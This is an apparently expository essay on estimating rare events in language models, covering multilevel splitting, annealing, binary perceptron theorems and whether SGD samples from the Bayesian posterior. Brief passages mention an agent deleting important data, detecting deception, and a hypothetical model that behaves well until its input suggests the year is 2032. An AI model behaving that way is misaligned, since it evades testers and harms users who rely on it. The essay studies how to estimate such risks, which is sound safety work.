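Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It needs a score s(w) that rises towards the event, and a series of thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, up to the value that defines the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the identity behind it:

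P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

For the coin, the score is the number of heads. About one sequence in ten has at least 57 heads, and about one in a hundred has at least 62, so 57 and 62 could be the first two thresholds.

Suppose an event has probability 10^−9 and we choose nine thresholds so that each stage has probability 0.1. We draw 1,000 samples from P and keep the 100 or so that pass the first threshold. We then copy each survivor ten times and make small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the threshold. The rules for accepting changes must preserve the conditional distribution. Once the copies have spread out, they serve as the 1,000 samples for the next stage.

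After nine stages, about 100 samples have reached the event. The method has used 9,000 samples, whereas direct sampling needs about a billion draws for each success. If each copy needs 100 small changes, each of which requires an evaluation, the total rises to about 800,000 evaluations. That is still less than a thousandth of the number direct sampling needs for one success.

Multiplying the nine observed fractions gives an estimate of the probability. If the samples at each stage are close to independent, the estimate's typical error is about 29 per cent. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion draws to match that accuracy. For an event with probability 10^−1000, a thousand stages with 111,000 samples each, or 111 million samples in total, would give the same accuracy. The total number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of ln(1/p) rather than with 1/p.

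*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) describes the practical problems of estimating each conditional probability efficiently and choosing the thresholds. It also covers the common adaptive version, which sets each threshold from the scores of the current samples.

Annealing strengthens the tilt in steps. For the coin, we could raise θ from 0 to ln 4 in ten equal steps, starting the sampler at each new strength from the samples it produced at the previous one. The KL divergence between neighbouring distributions is then between 0.16 and 0.24 nats, compared with 19.3 nats for a single step from 0 to ln 4. The ten divergences add up to about 2.1 nats.

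### How training by gradients is similar

Gradient descent also makes progress through many small improvements, with the loss as its score. Networks that predict text well are extraordinarily rare among random networks, but once a network predicts text fairly well, small changes that lower its loss a little further are common, and the gradient shows which they are. Training produced Pythia 31M, although Scherlis and Belrose's estimate implies that finding an equivalent network by drawing random weights would take about 10^(360 million) attempts.

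Ordinary training resembles splitting only in that both can reach a low loss. Splitting keeps a population of samples, and its random changes preserve each region's share of the probability. Ordinary training follows one setting of the weights and does not preserve those shares, so it can reach a region with a high posterior probability or one with a low posterior probability that is easier to get to. Langevin sampling is closer to annealing if the noise falls slowly enough, and some methods anneal several coupled copies of a network.

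### Searches without partial credit

Suppose that exactly one of 2^100 settings is a working password and every other setting scores zero. Any threshold above zero selects that same setting, so there are no intermediate stages. A guesser needs about 6 × 10^29 attempts on average, which would take 20 trillion years at a billion attempts a second. If the score were instead the number of correct digits among the password's 100 binary digits, changing one digit at a time would find the password in about 100 attempts.

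Conditioning on the password takes 69 nats in both cases. Tilting by the score with θ = 80 would make the password about 44,000 times as likely as everything else combined, so a distribution that makes it nearly certain is easy to write down. Carlsmith's point that 100 halvings can overcome odds of 2^100 to 1 assumes that we can tell at each step which half to keep.

Many of the properties that matter for safety are binary. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether an AI agent has made a series of tool calls that deleted important data. An ideal score for a half-finished output would be the probability that the event eventually happens. Calculating this exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs. Before the first token,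 the ideal score is also the probability we wanted to estimate.

Gradient methods have a similar problem with parity functions, even though the data determine the answer. Suppose a network has 100 on/off inputs, and the target is 1 if an even number of inputs in a secret subset are on and −1 otherwise. There are 2^100 possible subsets. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so after 110 examples the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is about 0.001. If the prior gives every subset the same probability, the posterior almost certainly gives the right one all the probability. A computer can find it quickly by algebra, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

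Gradient descent gets almost no information about the subset. With squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on the target is, up to a constant, the average over inputs of

target × derivative of the network's output

Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The sum of the squares of this average over all 2^100 possible targets is therefore at most the derivative's mean square. For a typical target, this makes the useful signal about 2^−50, or 10^−15, of the derivative's typical size. Averaging over m examples leaves noise of about 1/√m, so detecting the signal would take about 2^100 examples.

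Parity is much easier when the subset is known to be small. One hundred inputs form only 4,950 pairs, so by the same calculation the signal is about one seventieth of the derivative's typical size. This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that networks could learn the parity of two inputs.

### When the best region changes abruptly

Intermediate steps can also lead a sampler away from the target region. Suppose a sequence of 100 flips scores one point per head, except that the all-tails sequence scores 200. For small θ, the tilted distribution favours sequences with somewhat more heads than tails. Once θ passes 0.48, the all-tails sequence is more probable than all the others combined, and at θ = 1 the odds in its favour are about 10^30 to 1.

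A sampler that changes one flip at a time would almost never find all tails. As θ rises, the sampler drifts towards more heads, and at θ = 1 it stays near 73 heads. To reach all tails, it would have to pass through sequences with fewer and fewer heads, each less probable than the last. Raising θ more slowly doesn't help, because the head-heavy region is locally stable at every θ. Splitting fails in the same way. All heads and all tails are equally likely among sequences that score at least 100, but splitting would almost certainly end with only copies of all heads.

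Physicists call such a sudden change in the typical state a first-order phase transition. Very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point for a similar reason, because a small ice crystal has to form before the rest can freeze. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorems gives the sample size needed for tilted distributions in large systems, assuming no such transition occurs at the target strength.

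As the number of examples grows, the posterior can change in the same way. In the earlier example of two solutions, A overtook B at about 671,000 examples, but nothing special happens near B at that point. If higher losses surround B, a sampler that makes small moves can stay near B long after A has most of the posterior.

### Sampling unusual text

Dorman and colleagues used annealing in their study of hard-to-read completions from the small language model TinyStories-8M. Each completion was 100 tokens long and followed the same opening about a rhinoceros in a forest. Their readability score rises with the number of letters per word and words per sentence, and they capped it at 15, about the level of a university student.

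Their method, transition path sampling, cuts the current completion at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new score is higher, the method accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts the change with probability exp(−θ × the drop in score). Dorman and colleagues give the example of a completion that scores 2.26 and a proposed replacement that scores 0.91. The acceptance probability is 0.87, which corresponds to a θ of 0.1.

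To reach extreme scores, they annealed through ten strengths in each direction, running each chain for 40,000 steps at each strength. They discarded the first tenth of the steps, along with any strength at which the chains' results differed too much. The sampling took about 400 million tokens, the same number as the 4.2 million direct samples they used for comparison.

The tilted samples reached far smaller probabilities than direct sampling could, an improvement that Dorman and colleagues put at a factor of 10^8. The most extreme completions were often a syllable such as "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the model gave a surprisingly high probability. But the estimates in the tails are rough. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly their own size, and strongly tilted chains often got stuck in repetitive text.

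Dorman and colleagues warn that the method doesn't work directly on yes-or-no properties, because the distribution can't shift gradually. For unsafe text, they suggest tilting by a stand-in such as the number of suspicious words. Yang and colleagues tested the sampler on events whose probabilities they had established independently, and it produced no examples of events rarer than about 10^−5. They attribute this to the sampler's local edits, which make isolated kinds of output hard to reach.

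Their own method trains a modified copy of the model to produce the event more often, using a separate score with a usable gradient. It then weights the copy's outputs to recover the event's probability under the original model. A penalty keeps the copy from concentrating on a few easy examples, which would leave other ways for the event to happen almost unsampled. For events with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9 that depended on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95 per cent of estimates for events with probabilities below 10^−7 were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The true probabilities of these events could be checked, so the results don't show that a good score exists for something like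 deception.

### Estimating a probability without finding an example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, studied a related problem in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. Its researchers fed random text to language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method was limited to about the computation of 65,000 model runs, so direct sampling would almost always have returned zero.

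Two of the methods used importance sampling. One reweighted each input token separately, according to how much that token tended to raise the target token's score. The other reweighted whole inputs by that score and sampled them with a random walk. A third method recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent, which turned n records into n² artificial ones.

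Both importance-sampling methods beat the third method, which beat direct sampling. The separate tilt did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones. Parulekar and Liu later found a weakness in this comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. But ARC had adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

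Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity, using the target token's lead over its closest rival as the score. The recombination method's estimates tended to be too high. Splitting gave less biased estimates, but they varied more from token to token. The recombination method did better under an error measure that penalized underestimates heavily. Splitting relied on a fitted approximation to the model's normal activity, and some of its worst underestimates came from errors in that approximation.

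The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks inside models mainly because finding an example can be infeasible even when estimating its probability is easy. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the probability that an input produces it, 2^−256. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until its input contains strong enough evidence that the year is 2032. Testers might never write such an input, but a method that examined the model's internals might find the part that checks the date.

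ARC has since made progress on this approach for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate the distribution of activity at each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. They compared this method with direct sampling on networks 256 units wide, using a similar amount of computation for each, equivalent to about 5,700 samples. Their method's typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times too small for those samples to detect. It still did better than the alternatives at probabilities nearly 10,000 times too small.

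These guarantees don't extend to trained networks, whose weights contain structure that the method would have to identify. Wu and colleagues expect that identifying this structure will probably require information about how training produced the weights.

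## Can training end where the posterior puts almost no mass?

A training method only has to find weights that fit the data, so it can succeed in a region with almost no posterior probability. A sampler, by contrast, fails if it misses the region that holds most of the distribution. For a very simple network called the binary perceptron, mathematicians have proved that when some training methods succeed, the weights they find are almost always in a region with almost no posterior probability.

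### The binary perceptron

A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 otherwise. In the binary version, every weight is either +1 or −1. Here n is the number of weights, not examples, so there are 2^n possible settings of the weights. The task is to classify αn random patterns, each a list of n random inputs with a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a coin flip. The number of patterns per weight, α, is called the density. A solution is a setting that classifies every pattern correctly.

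Suppose the prior gives every setting the same probability, and the likelihood is 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. The posterior is then uniform over the solutions. A random setting classifies each pattern correctly with probability one half, so with 1,000 weights and 300 patterns the solutions' total prior probability averages 2^−300, or about 5 × 10^−91. There are still 2^700 solutions on average.

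This average count overestimates the density at which solutions run out, putting it at 1, because a few unusual sets of patterns have a huge number of solutions. The physicists Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that solutions run out at a density of about 0.833, and mathematicians have recently completed a proof of this.

### Almost every solution is isolated

Physicists also predicted that a typical solution has no others near it. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, October 2026) proved this. At every density, there is some fraction δ such that all but a vanishing share of the solutions have no other solution within δn flips, where a flip changes the sign of one weight. This property is known as strong freezing. The share of solutions that do have another within that distance is at most e^(−c√n), for some constant c, except with a similarly small probability.

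A rough calculation shows why solutions are so far apart. Suppose a setting of 100,000 weights correctly classifies 30,000 patterns whose inputs are drawn from a Gaussian. Flipping one weight changes the total for every pattern, and each pattern has about a 0.2 per cent chance of becoming misclassified. The chance that all 30,000 stay correct is about 6 × 10^−27, so almost certainly none of the 100,000 possible single flips gives another solution.

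Flipping more weights gives many more combinations to try, but each combination is more likely to break a pattern. In this example, the expected number of other solutions stays below one until about 50 flips, or about 0.05 per cent of the weights. The empty region around a solution can therefore be too wide for a search that changes a few weights at a time, even when it spans only a very small fraction of the weights.

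This calculation chooses the setting first and then finds patterns that fit it. Strong freezing is about a random solution to patterns drawn beforehand, which is harder to analyse because the number of solutions varies so much from one set of patterns to another. Gong and Li's main step was to draw the number of patterns from a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of patterns that rule out different groups of settings independent. Each extra pattern can only remove solutions, so it makes a given neighbour less likely to survive but increases the posterior share of each solution that does. Because these effects oppose each other, Gong and Li could bound the number of close pairs without knowing how much the total number of solutions varies.

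### Algorithms succeed anyway

Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that an efficient algorithm finds solutions at densities below 0.005, and Li, Schramm and Zhou later raised this limit to 0.1. If all solutions were isolated, we might expect every efficient algorithm to fail, because searching for an isolated solution is like guessing a password, where being close doesn't help.

Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, raised it again, to about 0.327. Their algorithm is online, meaning it sets the weights one at a time and never changes them. It sets each weight using the corresponding input in every pattern. Each pattern has a running total, which must end up on the correct side of zero. If we flip the sign of every input in the patterns labelled −1, the correct side is always positive.

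The algorithm can push these totals up only so far by choosing the sign of each weight. If it always chose the sign that raised most of the totals, at a density of 0.3 they would end up about 1.46 standard deviations above zero on average, but about 7 per cent of the patterns would still be below zero. The algorithm therefore has to push harder on the patterns with the lowest totals. Jo and Lee worked out the best way to do this and proved that no online algorithm can succeed reliably above a certain density, which is between 0.327 and 0.367.

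Other algorithms do better in experiments, though without a proof. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four that solve random problems in time almost proportional to the problem's size. The highest density at which each one succeeds is between 0.69 and 0.75.

### Rare clusters of solutions

To explain this, physicists proposed that algorithms find atypical solutions. A few solutions belong to large connected clusters, in which one can move from solution to solution by flipping one weight at a time. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that such clusters exist when the density is low enough. The largest clusters contain pairs of solutions that differ in almost every weight.

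They also gave an algorithm, based on Kim and Roche's method, that finds solutions in these clusters in time that grows as n². The algorithm first sets most of the weights arbitrarily. It then picks the patterns with the lowest totals and sets the next block of weights by a majority vote among them. It repeats this step with fewer patterns and smaller blocks until every total is high enough.

Strong freezing implies that these clusters together hold at most e^(−c√n) of the posterior, because every solution in a cluster has another solution one flip away. Adding more patterns of the same kind removes solutions, but the clusters stay rare because strong freezing holds at every density.

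Solutions in clusters tend to have a larger margin, which is the distance between zero and the lowest total. If every total is well above zero, flipping a few weights doesn't make any total negative. An isolated solution must have a tiny margin, because flipping any one of its weights makes at least one total negative. Abbe and colleagues proved that almost all solutions with a fixed positive margin lie in clusters whose width is proportional to n. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2023) studied a variant where each total must lie within a band around zero, and found that exponentially many other solutions surround large-margin solutions.

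### Can an algorithm find an isolated solution?

Two results from 2026 show that large classes of algorithms can't find isolated solutions. The existence of clusters alone doesn't prove that algorithms end up in them, because isolated solutions are far more numerous and an algorithm might have some way of finding a few.

In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that, at any density, an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842 if its output changes very little when the patterns change slightly.

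To see where this number comes from, suppose a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability s. If the patterns change slightly, the algorithm's new output must be close to its old one. If the new output is an isolated solution, no other solution is nearby. So with probability about s, a small region around the old output contains exactly one solution to the changed problem.

Suppose this region is divided into two parts. All the settings in it are similar, so if one fits the new patterns, the others are more likely to fit too, and both parts fairly often contain a solution. Gong and colleagues show that the parts can be chosen so that this happens with probability at least 2s²/9. But the region then contains at least two solutions, which can happen with probability at most 1 − s. So 2s²/9 ≤ 1 − s, which holds only if s is at most 0.842.

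This bound alone would allow a stable algorithm to find isolated solutions most of the time. But Gong and colleagues also proved that if a stable algorithm finds a solution, isolated or not, with probability close to 1, it finds an isolated one with probability close to 0. Kim and Roche's algorithm is stable and finds a solution with probability close to 1, so its solutions are almost never isolated.

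It is unclear whether Jo and Lee's algorithm is stable in this sense, but a theorem about online algorithms applies to it either way. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, November 2026) proves that at every density, the probability that an online algorithm finds an isolated solution approaches zero as n grows, even with unlimited time and memory. The theorem also covers solutions that are much less isolated than typical ones, as long as the distance to the nearest other solution grows faster than the fourth power of ln n.

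The proof concerns the last r weights the algorithm sets, where r is smaller than the distance from an isolated solution to the nearest other solution. Any two ways of setting these weights differ in at most r of them, so at most one way gives an isolated solution. To reach such a solution, the algorithm has to choose the correct sign for every remaining weight.

The next step shows that the algorithm must stop adapting. A column is the set of inputs, across all the patterns, that one weight multiplies. The r remaining columns are all drawn from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to come next. If the algorithm's current rule would give even one of them the wrong sign, there is at least a 1 in r chance that this column comes next and makes the attempt fail.

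An attempt can fail in this way only once, so the chances of failing at each step add up to at most 1. The sum of 1/r grows without bound as the range of r gets longer, so the probability that the current rule is wrong about some remaining column can't stay large throughout a long enough range. So for some r, almost every successful run gives all the last r weights the signs a single fixed rule would choose.

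But a fixed rule almost never produces an isolated solution. It changes the totals by a sum of r independent random contributions with the same distribution, so the result is approximately Gaussian. For the solution to be isolated, reversing any one of the last r signs must make some pattern wrong, so at least one total must be only just high enough. The totals must therefore lie in a thin layer along the edge of the allowed region, and the probability that a Gaussian lands there approaches zero as r grows, even though the number of patterns also grows.

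A random draw from the posterior is isolated with probability close to 1, but Jo and Lee's algorithm, at densities where it works, finds a solution that is not isolated with probability close to 1. Knowing a property's posterior probability would therefore not help us predict how often training produces it here.

Sampling from the posterior may be infeasible, and finding a typical solution can be hard even when finding some solution is easy. Gong and colleagues cite a proof by El Alaoui and Gamarnik that, in the variant with a band around zero, stable algorithms cannot sample even approximately from the uniform distribution over solutions.

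### Reweighting by the number of nearby solutions

If the posterior doesn't describe what these algorithms find, another distribution might. Baldassi and colleagues proposed in 2015 to weight each solution w by

N(w)^y = exp(y · ln N(w))

where N(w) is the number of solutions at a chosen distance from w, and y sets the strength. The logarithm of N(w) is the local entropy, which they also divide by n. This is an exponential tilt of the posterior, with the local entropy as the measured quantity.

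For example, suppose there are a million isolated solutions and one cluster of 1,000 solutions that are all close to one another. Let N(w) be the number of solutions near w, including w itself. Then N(w) is 1 for an isolated solution and 1,000 for a solution in the cluster.

| y | Weight of each isolated solution | Weight of each solution in the cluster | Cluster's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
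| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The distribution in the last row has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the one in the first. The cluster overtakes the isolated solutions in total probability at y = 1 because the number of isolated solutions is the square of the number in the cluster. If it were the cube, this would happen at y = 2. A modest y can therefore be enough to favor the cluster even when both numbers grow exponentially with n, as they do in the perceptron.

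This reweighting toward crowded regions has to come from how the algorithm searches. The training data can't produce it, because every solution has the same likelihood.

### Coupled copies

In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016) avoid the difficult task of counting the solutions around a setting. When y is a whole number, they use y copies of the network and require each copy to be a solution close to a shared reference setting. In the toy example with y = 2, there is only one way to place two copies around an isolated solution, since both must sit exactly on it, but there are 1,000 × 1,000 ways around a solution in the cluster. A sampler that draws whole arrangements of copies with equal probability therefore chooses each reference in proportion to N(w)², without calculating N(w).

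In practice, they replaced these strict requirements with penalties. One penalty depends on how many weights would have to change to correct each copy's mistakes, and another pulls the copies together. The sampler proposes flips and gradually strengthens both penalties, so the copies explore a wide area at first and then close in on a smaller one. Without the pull, the method is ordinary annealing on several separate copies.

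They compared the two versions using three copies at a density of 0.3, with ten random problems of each size. The number of steps needed to find a solution grew roughly as n^1.7 with the pull and exponentially without it. For 6,401 weights, the fitted curves give about 400,000 steps with the pull and about three billion without it. The version without the pull didn't solve any of the problems of that size in a reasonable time.

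The curves cover a limited range of sizes, so they don't prove that the coupled method stays efficient for much larger networks. The researchers also tuned each version separately for each problem, and the coupled version had two more parameters to tune. They say this advantage could not explain such a large difference, and that the comparison was much the same when they used one choice of parameters for all problems of a given size.

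The pull also helped gradient descent. On a two-layer network with 1,605 binary weights, seven coupled copies could fit almost 0.6 random patterns per weight, compared with about 0.3 for seven separate copies.

### Searching for crowded regions directly

*Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) describes a related algorithm, which estimates the number of solutions around the current setting and accepts flips that increase it. The algorithm ignores the number of mistakes, but it still solves the problem because the setting with the most solutions around it is very likely to be a solution itself.

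This works because local entropy varies much more smoothly than the number of mistakes, so a search that only accepts improvements rarely gets stuck, at least up to a density of about 0.65. The search uses belief propagation, a message-passing method, to estimate the number of nearby solutions, and such estimates are less reliable for some other problems.

Evidence also suggests that existing algorithms find crowded regions even though they aren't designed to. Baldassi and colleagues started from solutions found by one of the four fast algorithms and made random flips that always led to another solution. They could travel a distance proportional to n this way. They also estimated far more solutions at each distance than the theory predicts for a typical solution.

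The theory may explain why these algorithms stop working before solutions run out. Below a density of about 0.77, the number of solutions around the centre of the densest region keeps rising with distance. Above it, the calculation breaks down at some distances, which Baldassi and colleagues take as a sign that the connected structure has split into separate pieces. The best fast algorithms stop working at about 0.75, just below that threshold.

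Barbier and colleagues describe a conjecture, based on this idea, that finding a solution is easy exactly when the number of solutions around some rare solution keeps rising with distance. For the variant with a band around zero, at low densities, the conjecture implies that the problem is easy for somewhat narrower bands than any algorithm has yet been proven to handle, so either better algorithms exist or the conjecture is wrong.

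### From the perceptron to deep networks

The perceptron result depends heavily on the weights being binary. If weights can take any value, a setting that classifies every pattern with some margin still does so after a small enough change, so it can't be isolated in the same way. The posterior also puts more mass on wide regions without any reweighting. For a perceptron with continuous weights, the solutions form a single convex region, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The solutions of deep networks don't form a convex region, but they aren't as sharply separated as those of the binary perceptron.

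*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extends the analysis from weights with two possible values to weights with several discrete values. It again finds that most solutions are isolated, but that there are rare dense regions of solutions that algorithms can reach.

The theorems also assume random labels, which leave nothing to learn beyond the training patterns, so they don't tell us which solutions generalise. Baldassi and colleagues studied the case where another binary perceptron, the teacher, produces the labels. Typical solutions were again isolated, and so was the teacher. A fast algorithm found solutions that made fewer mistakes on new patterns than a typical draw from the posterior, but averaging the predictions of all the solutions in the posterior gave fewer mistakes still.

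The theorems also cover only a single neuron, in the limit of infinitely many weights. The evidence for larger networks comes from experiments. Baldassi and colleagues trained a multilayer network with about ten million binary weights to recognise handwritten digits. It fitted the training images perfectly and misclassified 1.25 per cent of new ones. When they moved away from the trained weights, through others that also fitted the training images perfectly, the error on new images increased. This suggests that training had found an unusually good part of the cluster, but it doesn't show how much of the posterior that part holds.

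In their 2016 paper, Baldassi and colleagues say further work is needed to find out whether the same thing happens in modern deep networks. They point to a similar method, elastic averaging SGD, which other researchers designed to train one network on several computers. Each computer trains its own copy, and a pull towards a shared reference keeps the copies together. The method improved both training and test errors, but it also used other techniques, so the effect of the pull is hard to isolate.

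Chaudhari and several of the same researchers adapted the idea to deep networks with continuous weights in a method called Entropy-SGD. Before each update, it uses Langevin sampling to explore low-loss settings near the current weights. It then moves the weights towards the average of the samples, which favours wide regions of low loss over narrow ones.

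## Does gradient descent on ordinary networks end where the posterior puts its mass?

Training a binary perceptron can end where the posterior puts almost no probability. Nobody has proved a comparable result for ordinary networks, which have continuous weights and many layers. Researchers have compared trained networks with random draws from the posterior, both in experiments and in simplified models. Whether training ends where the posterior puts most of its probability depends on the network's shape, the amount of data and the training settings.

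### Versions of the volume hypothesis

The strongest version of the volume hypothesis is that training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior. The chance of ending at particular weights would then depend only on the prior and the loss, not on the path training took. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks but a useful starting point.

They consider a weaker version more realistic. In this version, training ends in a given basin, meaning a whole region of low loss, with probability proportional to the basin's prior volume, but may favour some weights within it. If one basin has 90 per cent of the low-loss volume, nine runs in ten end there, even if they all end near its edge. This would be enough to predict how often training produces a property, as long as the networks in each basin either all have the property or all lack it.

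*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* uses "volume hypothesis" to mean that most of the weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data. That could be true even if volume had no effect on where training ends. Most experiments compare the test accuracy of trained networks with that of random networks that fit the same data, which are samples from the posterior. If the accuracies differ, training isn't sampling from that posterior, but it may not be even if they match, because very different networks can have the same accuracy.

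### When gradient descent does sample from the posterior

Langevin sampling makes the strong version true under certain conditions, which *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) sets out. Each step must use the gradient over all the training data, a weight decay term, and Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction. As the step size approaches zero and the training time approaches infinity, the probability density of the weights approaches

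exp(−(total loss + γ|w|²/2)/T), up to a constant

where γ is the strength of the weight decay and T, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. This is a posterior whose prior is a Gaussian with variance T/γ. The prior therefore comes from the weight decay and the noise, and the initialisation has no effect in the end. As T approaches zero, the distribution narrows to its highest peaks, as *Better Training using Weight-Constrained Stochastic Dynamics* (2021) describes.

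The main obstacle is the time required. Suppose that every path between two solutions passes through weights whose loss is 0.01 nats per example higher. With 10,000 examples and T = 1, the barrier is 100 nats high. The time to cross a barrier grows roughly as the exponential of its height divided by T, and e^100 is about 3 × 10^43. Scherlis and Belrose say that the strong version holds for Langevin sampling in principle, but only over unrealistically long times. Exploring the many-peaked posteriors of modern networks is a major challenge even for purpose-built samplers, according to *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026). *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that proofs that Langevin sampling converges for neural networks mostly rely on general assumptions about the posterior or cover special cases.

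### How the noise in SGD differs

SGD is noisy because it chooses the examples in each batch at random. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains when SGD resembles Langevin sampling. The steps must be small, the batches must be much smaller than the dataset, and the covariance of the noise must change slowly as the weights move. SGD then approximates a posterior at a temperature that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size.

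However, the noise in SGD is stronger in directions where the loss curves more steeply, and Scherlis and Belrose point out that this breaks the match on small scales. Suppose the loss is a bowl that curves ten times as steeply in one direction as in another. The posterior is then about 3.2 times as wide in the shallow direction as in the steep one. If the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature, SGD instead spreads the weights equally in both directions.

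Gradient descent without noise fails in the opposite way. It narrows an initially round cloud of weights exponentially faster in the steep direction than in the shallow one. When the cloud's shallow width has fallen to 37 per cent of its original value, it is about 8,100 times the steep width.

More generally, if SGD runs for a very long time with a small constant step size, its weights concentrate at the minima of a function that may differ from the loss, according to *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026). *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) leaves open what happens under SGD-like noise, which may have no Langevin-type equilibrium. The bowl example concerns weights within a single basin, so it doesn't contradict the weaker version of the hypothesis.

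### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) provided the best-known early evidence for the strong version in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same two-class problem, each from a new random initialisation, and stopped each run once the network classified every training example correctly. They counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test inputs, which let them estimate how often SGD finds each function.

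They compared these frequencies with the posterior probability of each function, the chance that a random network computes it given that the network fits the training data. Drawing random networks until enough fit would have taken far too long, so they estimated these probabilities with the Gaussian process approximation for very wide networks.

The two sets of probabilities agreed well for several kinds of network, on film reviews, radar data, and images of digits and clothing. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with high probability. Changing the optimiser or the batch size produced smaller but measurable differences. Mingard and colleagues concluded that what SGD finds depends mainly on the posterior and secondarily on the training settings.

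The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so its estimate of the posterior may be wrong for the finite networks in the experiments. The method also cannot measure how often SGD finds rare functions. If training produces some kind of network once in a hundred million runs, a million runs will almost certainly miss it, even if its posterior probability is much higher or lower.

### Guess and check

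"Guess and check" avoids the approximation by drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues found that networks obtained this way generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD, and proposed the volume hypothesis to explain why.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to an unusual initialisation. They repeated the comparison with a small image network and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks by each method. With initial weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

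Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its outputs are large. Once it classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are close to zero and SGD almost stops. The size of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class the network chooses. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training data, and SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case.

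This is strong evidence against the strong version for the posterior sampled by guess-and-check, where a network's likelihood is one if it classifies all 16 images correctly and zero otherwise. SGD minimises a loss that also falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct answers. A network that classifies all 16 images correctly gives each correct answer a probability of at least one half, so under this loss the likelihoods of two such networks can differ by a factor of up to 65,536. A posterior based on this loss might therefore be closer to what SGD finds, but the experiment didn't test that.

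Wider networks did better under SGD but not under guess and check. Deeper networks always did worse under guess and check, and about the same or worse under SGD. All these comparisons used at most 32 training images, because guessing at random between two classes labels all 32 correctly only once in 4.3 billion attempts.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess and check is infeasible for a language model, so Scherlis and Belrose measured the prior probability of the region around a trained network. The region contains all the weights they could reach in a straight line from the trained weights without changing the network's predictions by more than a set limit. For Pythia 31M, the limit was an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats, measured on 20 passages totaling 10,926 tokens.

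In each random direction, they searched for the distance r at which the change reached the limit. The region's volume is proportional to the average, over all directions, of r raised to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction in which r is 1 per cent larger counts about 10^134,000 times as much, so a few unusually long directions contribute almost all the volume.

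Random directions almost always miss the directions in which a region extends farthest. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and the region is an ellipsoid that extends 100 units along half of its axes and 1 unit along the others. A random direction mixes both kinds of axis and typically reaches the edge after only about 1.4 units. A volume estimate from such directions would be about 10^850 times too small.

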